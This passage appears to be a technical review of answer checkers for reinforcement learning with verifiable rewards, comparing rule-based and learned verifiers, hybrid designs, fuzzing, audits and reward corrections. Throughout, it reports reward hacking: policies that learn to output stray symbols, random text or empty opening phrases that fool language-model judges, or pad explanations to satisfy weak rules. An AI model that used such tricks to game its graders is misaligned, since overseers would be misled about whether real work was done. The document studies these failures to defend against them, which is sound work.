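Rule-based verifiers use little compute, give repeatable verdicts, and are not affected by persuasive wording in an answer. Low compute use matters in training, where Huang and colleagues needed 8,192 verdicts per step in the experiments described below. Gupta and Joshi say that DeepSeek used rules to reward DeepSeek-R1 because rules are hard for the policy to exploit. They consider this choice sound because wrong approvals harm training more than wrong rejections when J is the same.

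A learned verifier can recognise correct answers that no programmer anticipated. When a rule rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4, a small DeepSeek model converted the degrees to radians and accepted the answer. Learned verifiers can also judge work that has no fixed answer form for a rule to match, such as medical advice.

### Answers that rules cannot match

The case for learned verifiers is clearest when the answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. On 168 answers where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, o3 matched the human labels 94% of the time. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it doesn't show how accurate either checker is overall.

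The researchers then trained four models on such problems, with a language model as the verifier. Scores on a benchmark of similar problems rose by 7% to 18%. Because o3 graded that benchmark, bias in o3's grading could have inflated the gains. But the trained models also improved by 7.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, a competition with numerical answers that a rule can check.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compared many verifiers on VerifyBench, a set of answers with human labels. The rule-based Math-Verify was right on 67% of them, GPT-4o on 94% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 95%. Part of this gap probably comes from VerifyBench's text answers, since Math-Verify is a tool for mathematical expressions. On a harder version of the benchmark, Math-Verify scored 76% and beat six of the 18 learned verifiers, including two trained specifically to check answers.

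### One policy trained with different checkers

Huang and colleagues tested whether a more accurate checker produces a better model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B several times with GRPO and changed only the checker and the training problems. One checker was Math-Verify alone. The others were hybrids in which Math-Verify checked each answer first and a language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify rejected.

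The simplest hybrid used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier. On its own, this model approved only about 76% of correct maths answers, because it overcomplicated easy cases. Used as a second opinion, it raised the share of correct answers approved from about 93% to 96%.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. The hybrid with the tuned model approved about 97% of correct answers. Both hybrids had a precision of about 98%, so the tuned one looked slightly better before training began.

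The table shows results after training. The maths columns give the average score on six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and the science column gives accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions. general-verifier is another model that had already been fine-tuned to check answers.

| Checker used for rewards | Maths, DeepscaleR problems | Maths, Skywork-OR1 problems | General science |
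|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then the untuned model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Math-Verify, then the tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untuned model to the rules raised the result by 2.3 points over rules alone and made training take 25.7% longer. Training longer with rules alone did not make up the difference. A good hybrid helped more in general science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of correct answers.

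The tuned model did much worse than its accuracy suggested. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored answers to 1,000 training problems to provide an oracle reward. On the DeepscaleR problems, the training reward followed the oracle reward until about step 450, then rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy's benchmark accuracy also collapsed, but its score of 55.6 does not reflect this because it comes from the best checkpoint.

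The same divergence appeared at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in general science, where the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

### Why better accuracy did not help

The policy had learned to answer with a single meaningless symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case, the tuned verifier misread a stray symbol as notation around the correct number and concluded that the answer was equivalent to the reference.

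The accuracy test could not have revealed this weakness, because all its answers were models' real attempts to solve the problems. A verifier that approved every nonsense answer could still get a perfect score. The fine-tuning examples also came from real attempts, so the verifier got little training in rejecting nonsense.

Accuracy still matters up to a point. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But the two DeepSeek-based hybrids differed much less in accuracy, and the slightly more accurate one caused the collapse.

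Fine-tuning may not be the only reason. Huang and colleagues showed the tuned model the original question along with the answer and the reference. In the accuracy tests, the untuned model did not see the question and was told to reject nonsense. If the researchers kept these prompts during training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Another fine-tuned model, general-verifier, gave better results than rules alone on all three sets of problems.

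### Verifiers that only output a label

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly by replacing the answers to 471 maths problems with 13 kinds of junk, such as symbols, random text, and statements that the answer was correct.

| Verifier | Reasons before its verdict | Junk answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned DeepSeek model, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 12.3% |
| Tuned version of the same model | Yes | 18.8% |
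| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | Yes | 7.7% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | No | 0.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | No | 0.1% |

xVerify is a family of models trained to output only a label. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for its resistance. A model that reasons first writes text that a misleading answer can steer, and the verdict then depends on that text. Training on labels alone may also teach a model to ignore surface features that have nothing to do with correctness.

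This resistance persisted during training. With the larger xVerify model as the second checker, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every published checkpoint. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untuned model and 15.3% for rules alone.

The junk test did not reliably predict which model the policy would exploit. The untuned model approved 20.8% of the random text and the tuned one only 10.6%, yet the policy used random text to exploit the tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the untuned model's faults, so a stronger policy might have exploited that model too.

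Leaving out the reasoning does not protect every judge. Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy began writing only short, generic opening phrases, which their judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, kept approving. Gupta and Joshi report that one such phrase eventually made up 94% of the policy's outputs.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty phrases and symbols as responses to questions from five datasets, along with the reference answers. The 72-billion-parameter model approved 66.8% of these responses on average without written reasoning, and 50.9% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the same change raised the rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Since reasoning and voting lowered the approval rate for one judge but raised it for the other, xVerify's resistance probably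 comes as much from its training as from the form of its output.

The prompt can matter even more. Huang and colleagues also tested the 72-billion-parameter model, and it approved only 1.2% of their junk answers. The two tests used different junk answers, but much of the gap in approval rates probably comes from whether the judge saw the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the approval rate fell from 79% to 3% on one maths dataset and from 88% to zero on another. It fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended questions, which judges often need to see to assess the answers.

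Other judges in Zhao and colleagues' test approved fewer empty responses on average: 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may perform differently. Larger models were not always more reliable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced rejecting empty responses with judging ordinary ones accurately.

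Judges can learn to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model responses down to their first sentence, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge approved 0.1% of empty responses it had not been trained on. It also agreed with human labels as closely as GPT-4o did.

Zhao and colleagues did not use this judge to train a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers hardened a judge against known exploits. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found inputs that the hardened judges approved 9% to 31% of the time.

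Aggarwal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of reasoning. They argue that reward models that output a score without reasoning are easy to exploit, and they report better results from a model that reasons and compares several answers. The two positions may be compatible. The score-only models they describe learn from human preferences and have no reference answer, whereas xVerify only has to decide whether two answers match. Their reasoning model also learned to judge by training with verifiable rewards, so it still depended on checkable answers.

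### How much the policy gains

A much more accurate verifier may improve the policy only a little, even without exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, but that using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Xu and colleagues obtained larger gains with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers Prime Verifier rejects and outputs only "True" or "False". TinyV added about 6% to the training cost. A version that reasons first was too slow for regular use in training.

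| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are hard to verify | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

TinyV helped by giving GRPO more groups with mixed rewards to learn from. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer in about 50% of the groups, while language models that rechecked the answers found none in 35%.

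Most of the improvement was on the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to verify. Without it, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which Prime Verifier was known to wrongly reject answers, so TinyV had more errors to correct than it would in an ordinary dataset. However, they graded the three standard benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have rejected some correct answers that the policy had learned to give. A developer whose problems have simple numerical answers would probably see a small gain.

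### When the policy exploits the rule instead

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found that policies exploited the rules and left learned verifiers alone on a task where the rules tested a proxy for the goal. The evidence so far could suggest the opposite pattern.

In the experiment, a program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, another program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the relevant features and leaves out the rest.

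The researchers trained the model with this exact reward and with several weaker checkers. One weak rule tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Another measured how many of the relevant features the explanation mentioned and did not penalize irrelevant ones. A model can satisfy either rule by citing nearly every feature.

| Checker used for rewards | True score after training |
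|---|---|
| Exact reward, average of two runs | 0.871 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Rule that checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Rule that ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Rule that checks sufficiency, average of two runs | 0.653 |

The score before training was 0.731, so training with any of the last three checkers made the model worse. With the sufficiency rule, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three had determined the decision. With the rule that checked only the decision, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards in each group were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

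The language model, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It misidentified some of the features that explanations cited, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, as GRPO requires. It also tended to score explanations slightly too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, at the same rate of ranking errors, checkers biased towards high scores did more damage than those biased towards low scores.

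Haiku only extracted the cited features, and ordinary code calculated the score. A judge that decided the whole reward might not do as well, and Haiku's result comes from one run. The evidence against the sufficiency rule is stronger. The rule reduced the true score in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, and the reduction was statistically clear in seven. The reductions were much smaller than the original one, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with about 0.22, and the researchers could not explain why.

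### Two ways to combine checkers

A hybrid can approve an answer if either checker approves it, or only if both do. These designs have opposite effects on errors.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both rule-based and learned verifiers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, the rule-based verifier approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while the language model approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

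Suppose the two checkers make their errors independently. If approval by either is enough, a correct answer fails only when both reject it, and a wrong one fails only under the same condition:

false negative rate = 0.104 × 0.162 = 1.7%

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.336) = 33.6%

If both have to approve, a correct answer must pass twice, and a wrong answer must fool both checkers:

false negative rate = 1 − (1 − 0.104) × (1 − 0.162) = 24.9%

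false positive rate = 0 × 0.336 = 0%

| Design | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model alone | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Either approves | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.65 |
| Both approve | 0% | 24.9% | 0.75 |

With these error rates, the rule alone has the highest J. Letting the language model overturn the rule's rejections recovers 8.7% of correct answers but approves a third of wrong ones. Adding the model would raise J only if its false positive rate on the rejected answers were below 8.7%.

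The assumption that the two checkers make errors independently is doubtful, because an unusual answer can cause both to fail. Huang and colleagues' untuned model approved about 76% of correct answers overall but only 49% of those that Math-Verify had rejected. The real false negative rate for the "either" design is therefore probably above 1.7%, though it cannot exceed the rule's 10.4%. The false positive rates in the table don't depend on this assumption, because the rule approved no wrong answers.

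Most hybrids for mathematics, including TinyV and those of Huang and colleagues, use the "either" design. They can correct a rule's false rejections but not its false approvals, because the language model checks only what the rule rejected. To correct false approvals, the model must review what the rule approved, as in Failure-First's revised grading.

Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth only about two independent votes.

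A language model can also help without deciding individual rewards. Cai and colleagues use a small model to recheck some of the rule's rejections and estimate how often the rule is wrong, then adjust the training updates for that rate. Gupta and Joshi put the gain over a rule alone at 1.2 to 2.8 points. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) supplement the rule's all-or-nothing verdict with a continuous score from a reward model, since a rule can give too little credit to partly correct or alternative answers.

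### Choosing a design

For training on problems with short answers, a rule is the natural first choice. If it rejects many correct answers, a second checker that outputs only a label can recheck the rejected ones, preferably without seeing the question. The developer should still compare the training reward with an oracle reward throughout training, because the tuned verifier's failure appeared only after hundreds of steps. When answers are matrices or piecewise functions, a rule misses so many correct answers that a strong learned verifier is worth the extra computation and risk.

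A rule's resistance to persuasion offers little protection if the rule tests only a stand-in for the goal. The best remedy is a better rule, where one is possible. In Arunkumar and colleagues' task, a better rule would penalise irrelevant features. Where no rule can express the goal, a learned judge is needed, and one that tends to score too low is safer than one that tends to score too high.

Unlike a model in training, an agent in a pipeline doesn't usually learn from the checker's verdicts. The checker's weaknesses can still matter if the software retries a task until the checker approves it. If the checker wrongly approves 10% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of approving at least one of five failed attempts (1 − 0.9⁵).

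The right combination then depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 agent runs succeed, and a rule based on a stand-in for success approves 10% of the failures. For illustration, assume the other error rates match those from MATH-500 and errors are again independent.

| Design | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 20 | 83 |
| Either approves | 80 | 13 |
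| Both approve | 7 | 199 |

Compared with the rule alone, requiring both approvals prevents 13 false successes and adds 116 false rejections. This is worthwhile if a false success does more than about nine times as much harm as a false rejection. That could easily be true of refunds, where a false success leaves a customer without money and a false rejection may only mean that an employee looks at the case. Accepting either approval prevents 70 false rejections but adds 60 false successes, so it suits work where a false success is only slightly worse than a false rejection, such as suggesting tags for a photo.

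Requiring two checkers to approve a result helps much less if both rely on the same evidence, such as the agent's closing message. To verify a refund, a rule could query the payment records, and a language model could check what the records don't show, such as whether the agent followed company policy.

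## Testing and repairing a rule layer

### Feeding a checker wrong outputs before use

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray fuzzes checkers whose verdicts will serve as training rewards. A program starts from tasks with known answers and generates outputs with known faults. If the right answer is 12, it might write "12 was a first guess. Final answer: 15". A deliberately faulty checker and a stricter one judge every output, and the program logs both verdicts. Outputs that only the faulty checker approves point to a check it is missing.

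Ray tested checkers for simple arithmetic, JSON tool calls (such as a request to send an email) and short Python functions. The bad tool calls included wrong tool names, wrong values, extra fields and duplicate fields. Some bad programs returned memorised answers to the visible tests, and others only printed the expected result. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Wrong outputs per run | Approved by the faulty checker | Approved by the stricter checker | Most effective single fix |
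|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% | Require a marked final answer |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% | Check the values in the call |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% | Check the returned value and ignore printed text |

Ray also added the fixes one at a time. For tool calls, a checker that looked only for the required fields approved 87.4% of the wrong outputs. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 74.8%, checking the values to 37.4%, rejecting extra fields to 24.8% and rejecting duplicate fields to 12.4%. Requiring the output to be a single JSON object with no text around it reduced it to zero.

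These rates do not show how common such faults are in real checkers, because Ray wrote the faults and then generated outputs to trigger them. The zeros also call for caution because the tool-call and Python tests contained no correct outputs, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well. A smaller test with 16 wrong programs and four correct ones is more reassuring, since the stricter checker judged all 20 correctly.

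The method can also test existing software. Math-Verify approved 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic outputs, all of which mentioned the right number but never marked it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy approved none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct outputs, though the test set was small.

A deployer can use this method without a second checker, because the program generates each output to be either correct or incorrect. For a completion rule, one test case could be "Your refund request has been declined", which the regexes for completion phrases would wrongly accept. The test should also include correct outputs in unusual forms, such as Xin's equivalent rewrites. The deployer should then run any new check on both correct and incorrect outputs, since many of the model-written tests in Rajan's repair loop failed on the reference fix.

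### Sampling approvals during use

Fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake its designer thought to generate, so someone also has to read real outputs. Deployers tend to hear about false rejections, because people whose correct work is rejected have a reason to complain. False successes are easier to miss because they look like finished work, and reviewers will find them only among the approved outputs.

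Reviewing a sample of rejected runs helps find correct work that the rule wrongly rejected. It is also needed to estimate the false positive rate, which depends on the total number of failed runs.

Suppose a share e of all approvals is wrong. A random sample of n approvals then contains no wrong case with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest error share that is still plausible after a clean sample:

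e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all approvals are wrong. For a sample of n approvals with no errors, this limit is approximately 3/n. Zhu and Kang used the same reasoning when they cleaned their training data with a model judge. They found no errors in 100 of its decisions and concluded that its error rate was at most 3%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 approvals with no errors. A single error among 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

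The bound holds only if the reviewer recognises every wrong case. If the reviewer misses one in five, the bound for a sample of 300 with no wrong cases found rises to about 1.2%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a bad rule. If one keyword override produces 5% of approvals, a random sample of 300 approvals will include only about 15 from that override. Even if all 15 are right, up to 18% of the override's approvals could be wrong, so the override needs its own sample.

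Sampling is likely to miss rare faults. If a trigger is behind one approval in 1,000, 74% of samples of 300 approvals will not include it. Missing such a fault may be acceptable in a product, but a model in training can learn to produce the trigger, so the developer has to keep sampling as training continues.

### A hand audit that found no exploited rule

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements. They made each statement by removing one condition from a true theorem. A language model then wrote a separate Python checker for each of 4,707 statements. To earn a full reward, the model in training had to give a "witness", an example that meets the remaining conditions but contradicts the conclusion.

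One of the researchers judged 177 witnesses by hand, 101 that the checkers had approved and 76 they had rejected. The researcher agreed with 99 of the approvals and 74 of the rejections. One wrongly approved witness did not contradict the conclusion, and the other described an invalid mathematical object. One wrong rejection came from instructions to write `Matrix` where the checker needed `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the statement was still true without the missing condition, and the model had correctly declined to give a witness.

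Zouak and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to exploit a checker. They also traced none of the four errors to faulty checker code, though they do not explain how correct code approved a witness that did not refute the conclusion.

Two of the 101 approvals were wrong, or 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 7%. If the 101 approvals were a random sample, exploits probably account for less than 3% of approvals on these problems.

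The audit provides much less evidence about the 4,707 checkers as a whole. It covered at most 177 of them, and all the witnesses came from test statements that the model had not trained on. The model could have exploited a faulty checker for a training statement throughout training, and this sample would not show it. The audit also relied on one person's judgement, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

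### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who can't fix a checker but knows how often it errs can adjust the training instead. Cai and colleagues propose a backward and a forward correction. Both assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

The backward correction changes the reward so that its average equals the true reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give a formula of this kind:

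corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

If a checker has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, then J, the difference between the two, is 0.85. An approval counts as 1.06 and a rejection as −0.12. On average, correct answers then score 1 and wrong answers score 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

This correction requires both error rates and becomes erratic when the checker is inaccurate. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is only 0.1. An approval then counts as 6 and a rejection as −4, so a few lucky verdicts can dominate an update.

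The forward correction changes how much weight each answer gets in the update, and it needs only the false negative rate (FNR). A simple choice of weights shows why. Give each approved answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1. For the same checker, these are 0.05 and −0.95. The average weights are then:

correct answers: 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

wrong answers: 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.85

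The update makes wrong answers less likely and therefore correct ones more likely. As long as J is positive, the false positive rate affects only the size of the step. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate by rechecking about 10% of the rule's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that when false rejections depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2.

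GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This undoes any shift or rescaling, so it would cancel a correction applied directly to the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation the true rewards would have had.

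El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding, but these results call for caution because the experiments mostly used a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. When all problems share one pair of error rates, the correction in this version multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but does not change which answers the update favours.

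The results with standard GRPO also suggest that scores vary a lot between runs. One run used the corrected rewards but kept the ordinary division, which by the paper's algebra should be the same as no correction. It scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full correction, which scored 79.1%.

Neither correction suits errors that follow a pattern. A checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3, an example from Cai and colleagues, will do so every time. An answer with a trigger gets the same corrected reward as a right answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can exploit.

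Wrong reference answers are a documented problem. Zhu and Kang trained on data in which half of the references were wrong. Even when given the true error rates, the forward correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. The average error rate was misleading because it described neither half of the data. The checker made few errors when the reference was right, but rejected every correct answer when the reference was wrong.

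The correction also failed on the human mistakes in BIRD. Models trained with it were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on repaired data, and they did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Repairing the references worked, but one researcher had to propose each repair and another had to verify it.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why a developer cannot always find false successes by studying the training record more closely. Suppose a checker approves two different answers to a problem. The verdicts, policy updates and logs are the same whether the second answer is right or wrong. A program that uses only this record therefore cannot be guaranteed to detect the error, or to reduce false successes without also reducing correct answers. Knowledge of the task can remove this limit by ruling out one of the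 two possibilities.

Their remedy, projected audit correction, adds that knowledge by checking whether some of the approved answers are truly correct. From the wrong ones, the training program calculates the change to the policy that would make such answers less likely. It then removes the part of this change that would affect the overall approval rate. If g is the direction that raises the approval rate fastest, h is the direction that raises the probability of the audited false successes fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction, then:

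update = g − λ × (h − g × (g·h) / (g·g))

The term in the outer brackets is at right angles to g, so a small step along it leaves the approval rate almost unchanged. Every approved answer is either right or wrong, so if the correction makes wrong approvals less likely, it must make right ones more likely by about the same amount. Without the projection, the correction can also suppress correct answers that resemble the wrong ones. In a small simulation, the unprojected correction initially made both less likely.

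Moya and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned a reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

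| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With an audit of every approved answer | 97.2% |
| With an audit of a quarter of approved answers | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the checker approved 99.4% of the answers, so about 98% of its approvals were wrong.

Auditing was easy in the experiment because a program could determine the right answer and every prompt offered the same shortcut. In practice, auditing a quarter of all approvals could mean up to 2,048 audits per step in training like Huang and colleagues', which needed 8,192 verdicts per step. People could not do that many, so a stronger checker would have to do the audits, and it would make errors of its own. The theory also assumes that the original checker never rejects correct work, but most answer checkers sometimes do. Even so, the correction acts directly against the false successes, whereas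 the policy usually kept the trigger when Egashira and colleagues used a trusted checker on some of the training steps.

### Design choices and their costs

A rule layer should be able to return "unknown" when it cannot read an output. Without that option, ai-sast could report flawed code as clean. Zouak and colleagues describe a similar fault in a test where models judged whether theorems were true or false. All 347 theorems were true. When a response contained no clear answer, a fallback rule took the last "true" or "false" in the text as the answer, even if the model had run out of space mid-reasoning. The untrained model scored 86% with this rule and 27% when only clear answers counted. The best trained model scored 69% and 65%, so training seemed to do harm under the fallback rule and to help when only clear answers counted.

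Someone has to deal with the "unknown" cases. Leaving them out of the calculation during training could also teach a policy to write something unreadable whenever it would otherwise fail.

Where possible, a completion check should test the resulting state, such as the payment records for a refund, instead of the agent's words. The check needs access to those records, and it may have to wait until the payment appears. It also misses errors that leave no trace in the final state, so on some tasks the deployer still has to check what the agent looked up and told the user.

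When a rule overrides a verdict, the log should keep the original verdict, the rule and the reason. With such a log, a reviewer of the hackathon system that changed "unclear" to "yes" could have counted the changes and sampled them separately. Logs take up storage, may contain customers' private messages, and are of little use if nobody reads them.

Deployers should also pin the checker, which means keeping the same version and settings until they decide to change them. A new version of the τ²-bench grader changed 77 of 800 verdicts on old airline runs, and TorchRL silently uses a simpler comparison when Math-Verify is not installed. Pinning prevents such unexpected changes, but it also preserves old bugs. Before upgrading, the deployer has to run both versions on the same stored outputs and examine the differences.

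The last choice is whether to approve or block runs when the check itself breaks. The hackathon system approved by default when it could not reach its model. Blocking avoids false successes but delays good work. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a month, 80% of them succeed, and the check is unavailable for 1%. Approving the 100 unchecked runs would add 20 false successes, while blocking them would delay 80 successful runs. Blocking is better if a false success does more than four times as much harm as a delay.

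A rule layer can block a run without recording it as a failure. Deng's scoring script recorded failures when two systems produced no output. A safer design holds the run, stores "unknown" and repeats the check once the check is working again.
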